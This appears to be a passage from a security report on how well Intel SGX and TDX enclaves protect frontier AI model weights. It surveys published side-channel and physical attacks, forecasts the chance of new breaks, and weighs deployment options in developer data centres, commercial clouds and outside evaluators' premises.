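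| Sept 2026 | DDRop | All memory | Physical | No | Xeons with TDX and DDR5; patched | Out of scope |

Sorted by result and access, the attacks divide as follows.

| Access needed | Access pattern | Chosen data | All memory | Attestation key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User process | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Host control | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Physical | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

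These counts understate the number of attacks that reveal only access patterns. Van Schaik and colleagues list 26 kinds of attack on SGX up to 2022, many of which reveal only access patterns. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* cites five papers on side channels in TDX, but the table includes only one of them.

Software attacks that expose data have become rarer. Researchers published ten from 2018 to 2020, four from 2021 to 2023 and one since. Physical attacks have become more common, with one before 2025 and four since.

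### Thefts of attestation keys

SgxPectre, Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak stole attestation keys with software alone. WireTap and TEE.fail did so with physical access, if we count the key that certifies attestation keys. This tally leaves out DDRop, which forges reports without stealing a key, and the claim about Gemini Lake chips, which concerns a different key.

Since ÆPIC Leak, nobody appears to have published a software-only theft of an attestation key from a fully patched Intel server. The nearest case is the Rocket Lake server that van Schaik and colleagues used against the Secret network. They also extracted its attestation key, but they used ÆPIC Leak itself, and the server ran old microcode. Downfall extracted only a sealing key, from a laptop processor. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) also lists PMFault, Heckler,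 Sigy and TDXdown among the newer attacks, but none of these is known to have stolen an attestation key.

All four software thefts also took keys for EPID, the older attestation scheme, whose service Intel closed in 2025. The newer scheme may be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that the Intel enclave that certifies a TDX server's attestation key derives its signing key with the EGETKEY instruction. CrossTalk and MMIO Stale Data leaked the results of that instruction on older processors, so a similar flaw in a current Xeon could expose the signing key.

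### A simple forecast

Suppose breaks arrive independently, at an average rate of r per year. The chance of none in T years is e^(−rT), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−rT). Four software thefts in the 11 years since SGX arrived give r = 4/11, or about 0.36. Over three years, the chance of another is 1 − e^(−1.09), or 66%.

That figure depends on what counts as a separate break. SgxPectre, Foreshadow and SGAxe all use transient execution, so they could count as one break. WireTap and TEE.fail both exploit deterministic memory encryption, which *TEE Anchor* also calls a major root cause of Battering RAM. The figure also depends on the start date chosen. All periods in the table end in November 2026.

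| What is counted | Thefts | Years | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, since SGX arrived | 4 | 11 | 30% | 66% |
| Software, transient execution merged | 2 | 11 | 17% | 42% |
| Software, since January 2018 | 4 | 8.9 | 36% | 74% |
| Software, since January 2021 | 1 | 5.9 | 16% | 40% |
| Software, since ÆPIC Leak | 0 | 4.3 | 0% | 0% |
| Physical, since SGX arrived | 2 | 11 | 17% | 42% |
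| Physical, both merged | 1 | 11 | 9% | 24% |
| Physical, since January 2021 | 2 | 5.9 | 29% | 64% |
| Physical, since January 2025 | 2 | 1.9 | 65% | 96% |

An estimated rate of zero thefts per year is not credible, because 4.3 years would still pass without a theft about 5% of the time if the true rate were 0.7 per year. At that rate, the chance of a theft within three years would be 88%.

The percentages for physical thefts matter less than they seem to, because Intel does not plan to fix the existing physical attacks. An owner who expects a physical attacker with control of the host should assume the attack will work.

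More kinds of attack count for the file key, since an attacker can steal it without an attestation key. The record has 15 software attacks that exposed data of the attacker's choosing or more, which gives a 98% chance of another within three years. Counting only from January 2024 leaves one attack in 2.9 years, which gives a 64% chance. The lower figure is more reasonable for a current Xeon because many of the earlier attacks worked only on older processors, but it is based on a single attack.

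### How the forecast would have done in the past

In August 2022, just after ÆPIC Leak, the formula would have given a 91% chance of another software theft by November 2026, based on four in seven years. None appeared. In August 2025, it would have given a zero chance of a physical theft because nobody had published one, but WireTap and TEE.fail followed within three months.

One reason is that breaks come in clusters. Once researchers understand a weak component, they tend to find more flaws in it. RIDL, ZombieLoad and CacheOut all read the same fill buffers. Fabricked broke AMD's protection through the Infinity Fabric, and *Mior* (2026), by the same researchers, did so again.

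The number of publications also depends on how many people look for flaws and where they look. In its annual platform security report, Intel (2026) counts 31 vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware from 2023 to 2025, only five of which outsiders found. Such counts omit flaws that criminals or intelligence services keep secret, and flaws that researchers are withholding while Intel prepares a fix.

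The processors are also changing. Intel will drop SGX after Diamond Rapids and, according to Tom's Hardware, plans to extend TDX with post-quantum cryptography and trusted connections to devices. A rate measured on Skylake laptops is weak evidence about hardware and code that nobody has attacked yet.

There seems to be no confirmed public case of criminals or a government stealing secrets from an SGX enclave, though researchers have broken several services that relied on SGX. Kisand and Randmets write that automated tools for exploiting such flaws, including transient execution, are already in circulation, but neither these tools nor the published attacks are evidence of a theft. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because several of the published attacks leave no trace.

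### Will AI find flaws faster?

Google's 2025 review of TDX is the best available evidence. According to Valamehr, the reviewers combined manual work and their own tools with off-the-shelf AI, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. Simon Johnson, an Intel Fellow, said the review showed that AI can be used at scale to check products as complex as TDX.

Valamehr doesn't say how many of the five vulnerabilities the AI tools found. The earlier Google review, which Intel says took nine months, found ten vulnerabilities, or 1.1 per month. The 2025 review found one per month. This comparison shows no acceleration, but it is crude because the teams examined different code and the count leaves out lesser weaknesses. Newer models are also more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

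AI is likely to help most with finding flaws in firmware whose source code is public, such as the TDX module. Finding a leak like Downfall requires experiments on a real chip, though software can automate much of that work too. Intel can use the same tools before it sells a product, so faster discovery could mean fewer breaks in new processors and more in those already installed.

### Can an enclave be safe on shared hardware?

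The pessimistic view is that no enclave can be safe on a processor it shares with its attacker. Processors are fast partly because programs share caches, buffers and predictors, and any of these may hold traces of a secret. Foreshadow leaked data from the L1 cache, ZombieLoad from a fill buffer, ÆPIC Leak from the superqueue and Downfall from a vector buffer. Each time, the fixes for the earlier leaks failed to stop the new one. Kisand and Randmets add that nobody can prove a chip free of such flaws without full knowledge of its internals, and that a proof would be a monumental task even then.

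Leaks of this kind keep appearing. Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* describes TONTOU, an attack two MIT researchers presented in 2026. Defences against Spectre clear or isolate the branch predictor before sensitive code runs. TONTOU times an interrupt to arrive between that step and the protected jump, and the interrupt handler refills the predictor with misleading entries. On an older AMD processor, the attack read the operating system's memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. The researchers have no complete attack for Intel processors, where one would need particular software conditions.

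Another attack, Branch Target Reuse, exploits branch predictions left over from code that a program has since replaced. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives an expected leak rate of 5.7 kilobytes per second on Intel's Raptor Cove cores. Neither attack targets enclaves, but TONTOU depends on well-timed interrupts, which an attacker who controls the host can time far better than an ordinary program can.

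Swidowski and colleagues describe a similar problem in TDX, a flaw that let a hostile trust domain train the branch predictor and potentially read the TDX module's memory one bit at a time.

This evidence makes further leaks likely, but the design could still improve. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest letting developers mark enclave pages that the operating system may not swap out, which would have severely limited attacks such as CacheOut and ÆPIC Leak. They also suggest removing the operating system's control of the page tables. In TDX, Intel has since given control of the secure page tables to its own module.

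### Has scrutiny made Intel stronger than AMD?

Intel holds that its products have become stronger because so many people have attacked them. Intel supports this with a comparison with AMD.

| Vulnerabilities | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing firmware, 2023 to 2025 | 55 | 31 |
| Of these, found by outsiders | 19 | 5 |
| Found by outsiders in processors released since 2023 | 10 | 1 |

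Older data show the same pattern. Van Schaik and colleagues compared nine hardware flaws across processor generations and found that eight affected Skylake (2015) but only two affected Rocket Lake (2021). However, the newer chips had been exposed to attack for less time, and Downfall, disclosed in 2023, affected Ice Lake.

Events in 2026 also favour Intel. Besides Fabricked and the seed theft in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, researchers published two more software attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP. *Mior* redirects the security processor's reads and writes from memory to a device that the attacker controls. The startup checks pass, but the table that protects memory remains uninitialised. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the host can then change a virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* exploits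 AMD processors' use of a short hash of an address to predict where its data sits in the L1 cache. Two addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can briefly receive data that belongs to a protected virtual machine.

Over the same period, the migration flaw was the only comparable published attack on TDX.

But Intel compiled its comparison to promote its products, and the totals don't measure severity. The migration flaw alone exposed everything in a trust domain. The numbers also depend on what each company reports and how many outsiders study its chips. If researchers have lately concentrated on AMD, Intel would look safer even if its chips were no more secure.

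The comparison is also inconclusive for physical attacks, where Intel has sometimes done worse. DDRop, for example, had a more limited effect on AMD than on Intel, according to SC Media.

### Which attackers does an enclave stop?

The record suggests that SGX protects against some attackers and not others. Only two of the 24 attacks achieved their worst result from an ordinary user process, and Intel and the Linux developers have closed both routes. A patched enclave is therefore strong against another customer on the same machine.

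Between breaks, SGX protects model weights from an attacker who controls the host, but nobody can predict how long those intervals will last. On current Xeons, it fails if the attacker also has physical access, and no fix is expected.

The weak point in this account is that an owner can't always tell which kind of attacker is behind a quote, since it may come from a machine someone has tapped at home. *Proof of Cloud* therefore aims to show owners which data centre a virtual machine runs in. That could rule out a machine tapped at home, but not one that the data centre's staff have tapped.

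## Judging a proposed deployment for frontier weights

People who propose running a frontier model in an enclave usually name a processor and promise attestation, which is too little information to judge the deployment. The owner of the weights can work through these five questions in order.

1. Where are the weights unencrypted, and for how long?
2. Who controls the host, and who can open the machine?
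3. Which recorded attacks work with that access on that processor?
4. Which machines will the owner's key server accept?
5. What happens on the day someone publishes a new break?

### Where the weights are unencrypted

Frontier models mostly run on accelerators, such as graphics processors, so the weights are in accelerator memory most of the time. The CPU enclave often protects only the release of the file key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, describes three arrangements.

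- The accelerator passes attestation itself, receives the key and decrypts the weights. The CPU only forwards encrypted data, so breaking the CPU enclave does not expose the weights.
- The CPU enclave decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator and sends them on. The file key and all the weights pass through the CPU enclave at every start. TDX Connect provides the encrypted link for this arrangement.
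- The accelerator has no protection of its own, and the hardware merely lets nobody but the enclave use it. The weights cross the link unencrypted, and the paper warns that this is not airtight.

A large model also runs across several accelerators. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic doesn't cover the links between accelerators, so the model's owner has to ask whether those links are encrypted.

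A reviewer can learn little about the security of accelerators from the record of attacks on SGX and TDX. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that outsiders have trouble analysing NVIDIA's protection because the company publishes no specifications for it. A short list of published attacks on NVIDIA's accelerators is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

### Who can make the key server release the key

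An attacker who gets the key server to release the file key doesn't need to attack a processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for this server.

The cloud company's key service is the most convenient place to keep the decryption key. But anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account there can find the encrypted weights, change one access rule and decrypt them. The cloud company could do the same. A key server on the owner's machine removes that risk, but the owner has to build it securely and check attestation correctly.

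The third option is to run the key server inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. This protects the key from the owner's staff too. On someone else's hardware, however, the owner loses their best defence, which is to withhold the key from a machine with a known flaw. Some virtual-machine enclaves also lack secure storage, so the key server would have to keep the key in memory. Restarting it to install a fix would lose the key, unless another enclave had a copy. Given how often SGX has needed fixes, an owner who doesn't control the host should keep the key server elsewhere.

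### Matching attacks to access

The owner should answer the second question by considering what each organisation could do, not what its contract permits. A company that employs both the administrators and the technicians counts as a physical attacker with host control, even if no single employee has both kinds of access.

An attacker who controls only the host software on a fully patched Xeon with TDX can still use side channels, such as those in TDXdown, and unpublished flaws. An attacker who can also open the machine can use TEE.fail and DDRop or, on a 3rd generation Xeon, WireTap and Battering RAM. Intel doesn't plan to fix any of these four physical attacks.

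### A genuine quote from the wrong machine

Websites prove their identity to browsers with a certificate as part of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. Some enclave software combines TLS with attestation. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two such designs, one from Intel and one from a draft internet standard. Both send attestation evidence in place of the certificate, so the client learns what software is running but not whose server it has reached.

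An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the connection. Suppose the owner means to send a file key to a server in a guarded data centre. The host redirects the connection to a server in a rented garage. That server runs the same approved software but has an interposer on its memory. Its quote is genuine, so the owner's server sends it the key.

In a related attack, the attacker relays evidence by presenting a quote from a genuine machine on a connection that ends at his own. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a program that checks the logic of security protocols, to analyse seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection while TLS is still setting it up. All seven failed because they don't tie the evidence to the secret that protects the data sent afterwards.

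According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-33697*, the attacker must first extract the temporary private key that the enclave uses for the connection. Several attacks on SGX extracted keys of this kind. Poor random numbers could also expose the key, and Sardar and colleagues point to AMD processors that sometimes returned insufficiently random values while reporting success.

The researchers first reported the flaw in October 2025. One affected supplier, Cocos AI, announced it in February 2026, and the public catalogue of vulnerabilities listed it in March with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* names Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered both products vulnerable. By then, another supplier, Privasys,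 had switched to attestation after the connection is set up. In March, Sardar (2026) knew of no attack on that method.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects that the flaw lies in how software ties attestation to a connection, not in the hardware. He recommends checking the attestation before sending any secrets. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells software built this way, but his account of the cause is consistent with the researchers' own. If the owner encrypts the file key with a public key contained in the quote, someone who relays the quote can't decrypt the file key without the matching private key.

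That does not stop diversion to another genuine machine. To prevent this, the owner's server has to check that the processor that signed the quote is on a list. The quote doesn't show where the processor is, so someone could still move a listed server to the garage. The owner therefore needs separate evidence of location. For example, an inspector could record each processor's identity in the data centre and return to check that it is still there.

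### Preparing for the next break

Given the attacks so far, another software attack that could expose a file key is more likely than not within three years, so the owner will probably need a response plan. The plan should specify who is authorized to stop all key releases at any hour, which machines currently hold the weights, and where the model can run while those machines are out of service.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server disconnected except when an enclave needs to start, so that an attacker with a newly published method can't request a key before the owner has reacted. They also warn that if the owner retires an enclave build because of a bug but the key server still accepts its measurement, an attacker can start the old build, exploit the bug and receive the key.

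If a flaw has a fix, the host shuts down the enclaves, installs the fix and attests again. If it doesn't, the owner has to move the model to unaffected processors or decide that the people with access are trustworthy enough.

### Which conditions help

| Condition | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of named machines | Quotes signed with a key stolen elsewhere; diversion to unlisted machines | Attacks on a listed machine |
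| Refusal of out-of-date machines, using Intel's newest data | Attacks that Intel has fixed | Unpublished flaws, interposers, and theft from machines that already hold the key |
| No shared cores | Attacks by other customers on the same core | The host's own programs |
| Cryptographic memory integrity | DDRop's method of copying a victim's memory | TEE.fail, and forged launch measurements |
| Physical custody by someone the owner trusts | Interposers | Software attacks, and a dishonest custodian |
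| Short-lived keys | Use of a key stolen at an earlier start | Theft of the current key |
| Withholding part of the weights | Theft of the complete model | Theft of the part supplied |

Reserving whole processors is better than reserving cores, because CrossTalk leaked data from one core to another. But a host can still schedule its own program next to the enclave despite the reservation. Turning hyperthreading off doesn't fully prevent such leaks either, since Downfall worked from the same hyperthread after the enclave had stopped.

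Short-lived keys help less than they seem to. Many systems encrypt a file with one key and then encrypt that key with a second one. If the owner replaces only the second key, the first still opens the file. To get real benefit, the owner must re-encrypt the whole file with a new key for each start, which takes about 17 minutes per terabyte at one gigabyte per second. Even then, the weights are the same every time, so a thief needs to succeed only once. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a thief can store an encrypted copy for years and wait for a key to leak.

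Counting key releases can also miss some enclaves that hold the key. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* that a host can run many copies of the same SGX enclave on one machine. If one copy seals a secret to disk, all the others can open it without contacting the owner. Of the 72 SGX applications they studied, 14 were vulnerable to such copying, including a key management system. None of the seven machine-learning applications was vulnerable. Forbidding the enclave to seal the file key prevents other copies from getting it this way.

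If the host is hostile and can open the machine, withholding weights is the only condition that limits the loss. The others assume that the listed machines, their software or their custodians can be trusted.

### What RAND and the developers ask for

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts for its report on securing model weights. The report defines five security levels, and the top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand state attackers. Confidential computing, the general name for enclaves and protected virtual machines, is an SL4 measure and was one of two points on which the experts overwhelmingly agreed. But RAND described the technology as not ready for production in mid-2024.

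Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5: the hardware must protect against physical attacks, the key to the weights must be generated and stored inside the protected environment, and the code running there must be specified in advance, audited and signed. Current Xeons do not meet the first condition by themselves, because Intel places attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop outside its threat model. Guards and locks can make up for this only if the owner of the weights trusts whoever employs the guards.

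RAND also treats enclaves as one measure among many. It calls for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5, so the failure of any one layer should not expose the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list side channels, physical access and stolen attestation keys among the hardware risks that any such system inherits. They recommend watching for new disclosures and patching promptly, and they repeat RAND's advice that SL5 owners employ experts to search for unknown flaws. But their paper appeared in June 2025, a few months before WireTap, which no patch can stop. Its support for enclaves is also not fully independent of RAND's, because Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) notes that its chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

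RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators can build SL5 sites with proven technology, though in 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. These sites would divide the system into strictly separated parts, use one-way data links, and restrict connections, software changes and physical access. RAND accepts that this makes them unsuitable for general use and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

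### Common misreadings

Attestation compares a machine's software and fixes with a list, so it can't reveal a flaw that is missing from the list. The most frequent error is to assume that an attested machine is unbroken. The machines in SGAxe and TEE.fail had the best available attestation status when researchers extracted their keys. If the deployment uses a GPU, the owner of the weights also has to ask whether the CPU and GPU reports come from the same machine, because researchers have paired a forged TDX report with a genuine NVIDIA one.

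Some security guidance overstates how well enclaves resist physical attacks. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access" and lists SGX and TDX among the ready-made options. Battering RAM disproved that claim for SGX using a board that cost less than $50.

A buyer who searches the public vulnerability catalogue will also underestimate the risk. Sardar and colleagues note that WireTap and TEE.fail have no entry there, and that Intel rated TDXdown only 2.5 out of 10 for severity. Vendors leave out attacks they consider out of scope. Severity scores are also lower when an attack requires administrator rights, which an enclave's host already has.

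*private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes systems that Apple and Meta have released, and one that OpenAI plans, for processing users' data where even the provider can't read it. These systems protect the user from the company that runs the model, so they are not evidence that the company's weights would be safe on someone else's server.

Finally, some buyers assume that an attack is too expensive to worry about. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to make attacks uneconomic. The parts for a DDRop board cost $159, while RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra.

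### The developer's own data centre

The developer controls both the hosts and the building, so the enclave has to stop remote intruders and dishonest employees. An intruder who takes over a host can try any unpatched software attack. The developer also controls the network, so it can limit outgoing traffic to prevent theft of the weights, but this doesn't prevent theft of the file key. A technician could install an interposer, but only in a guarded room where colleagues might notice.

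The remaining questions are easy to answer here because the developer can identify every machine, keep the key server on separate hardware, and shut down vulnerable servers without anyone else's permission.

The developer should use enclaves in this case. If an enclave is breached, the data centre's ordinary security still protects the weights, provided the developer hasn't relaxed it. Neither is enough against the most capable states, and to defend against them the developer would need something like the sites RAND proposes.

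### A commercial cloud

The cloud company controls the hosts and employs the people who can open them. TDX with current fixes protects the weights from other customers and, until someone finds a new attack, from a single administrator who works remotely. It does not protect them from the company as a whole or from a government that can compel the company to cooperate.

The owner of the weights should require reserved servers, a list of their processors, Intel's newest reference data and cryptographic memory integrity. The owner should also forbid live migration and run the key server outside the cloud company's infrastructure. The owner should ask how the company separates administrators from technicians, and whether it can show who opened a given server and when. The contract should require the company to shut down vulnerable machines on the day of a disclosure and to explain any replica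 that disappears.

With these conditions, the deployment is acceptable to an owner who trusts the company's management and guards anyway and wants protection from individual staff and intruders. An owner who needs to keep the weights secret from the company itself should reject it.

### A server on an outside evaluator's premises

An outside evaluator may want to test a model on its own server, so that the developer can't watch or influence the tests. The evaluator then controls the host and can open the machine and work on it undisturbed for weeks. Even if the evaluator is honest, its office may have weaker locks and fewer guards than a data centre, which makes it attractive to thieves.

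NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers almost exactly this arrangement, with a proprietary model on a customer's own servers. It states that the server's operator should have no access to unencrypted weights or keys. But it excludes side channels and physical attacks from the design's protections, and an operator with the server in its own building is well placed to use both. In a white paper on AI, Intel says that enclaves at sites with little physical control offer security "approaching the assurance levels of secured data center environments." TEE.fail and DDRop refute that claim, because both work on current Xeons and need only brief physical access to the machine.

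The developer should not send the full weights to such a server. Allowing only a list of named machines doesn't help, because the attacker owns the named machine and may already have copied the weights by the time the next attack is disclosed.

An evaluator can run most tests over a connection to the developer's own servers. An enclave there could keep the evaluator's questions secret from the developer, and if it failed, it would expose test questions rather than a frontier model. For tests that need the model's internal values, the evaluator could submit code for the developer's servers to run.

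If part of the model has to be on the evaluator's premises, the developer can split it. The evaluator's server runs some of the layers and sends the intermediate result for each token to the developer's server, which runs the rest. If each result is 8,192 two-byte numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, then 1,000 tokens per second requires about 16 megabytes per second, which an ordinary office connection can carry. The developer has to keep a large share of the layers, since a thief who lacks only a few could train replacements.
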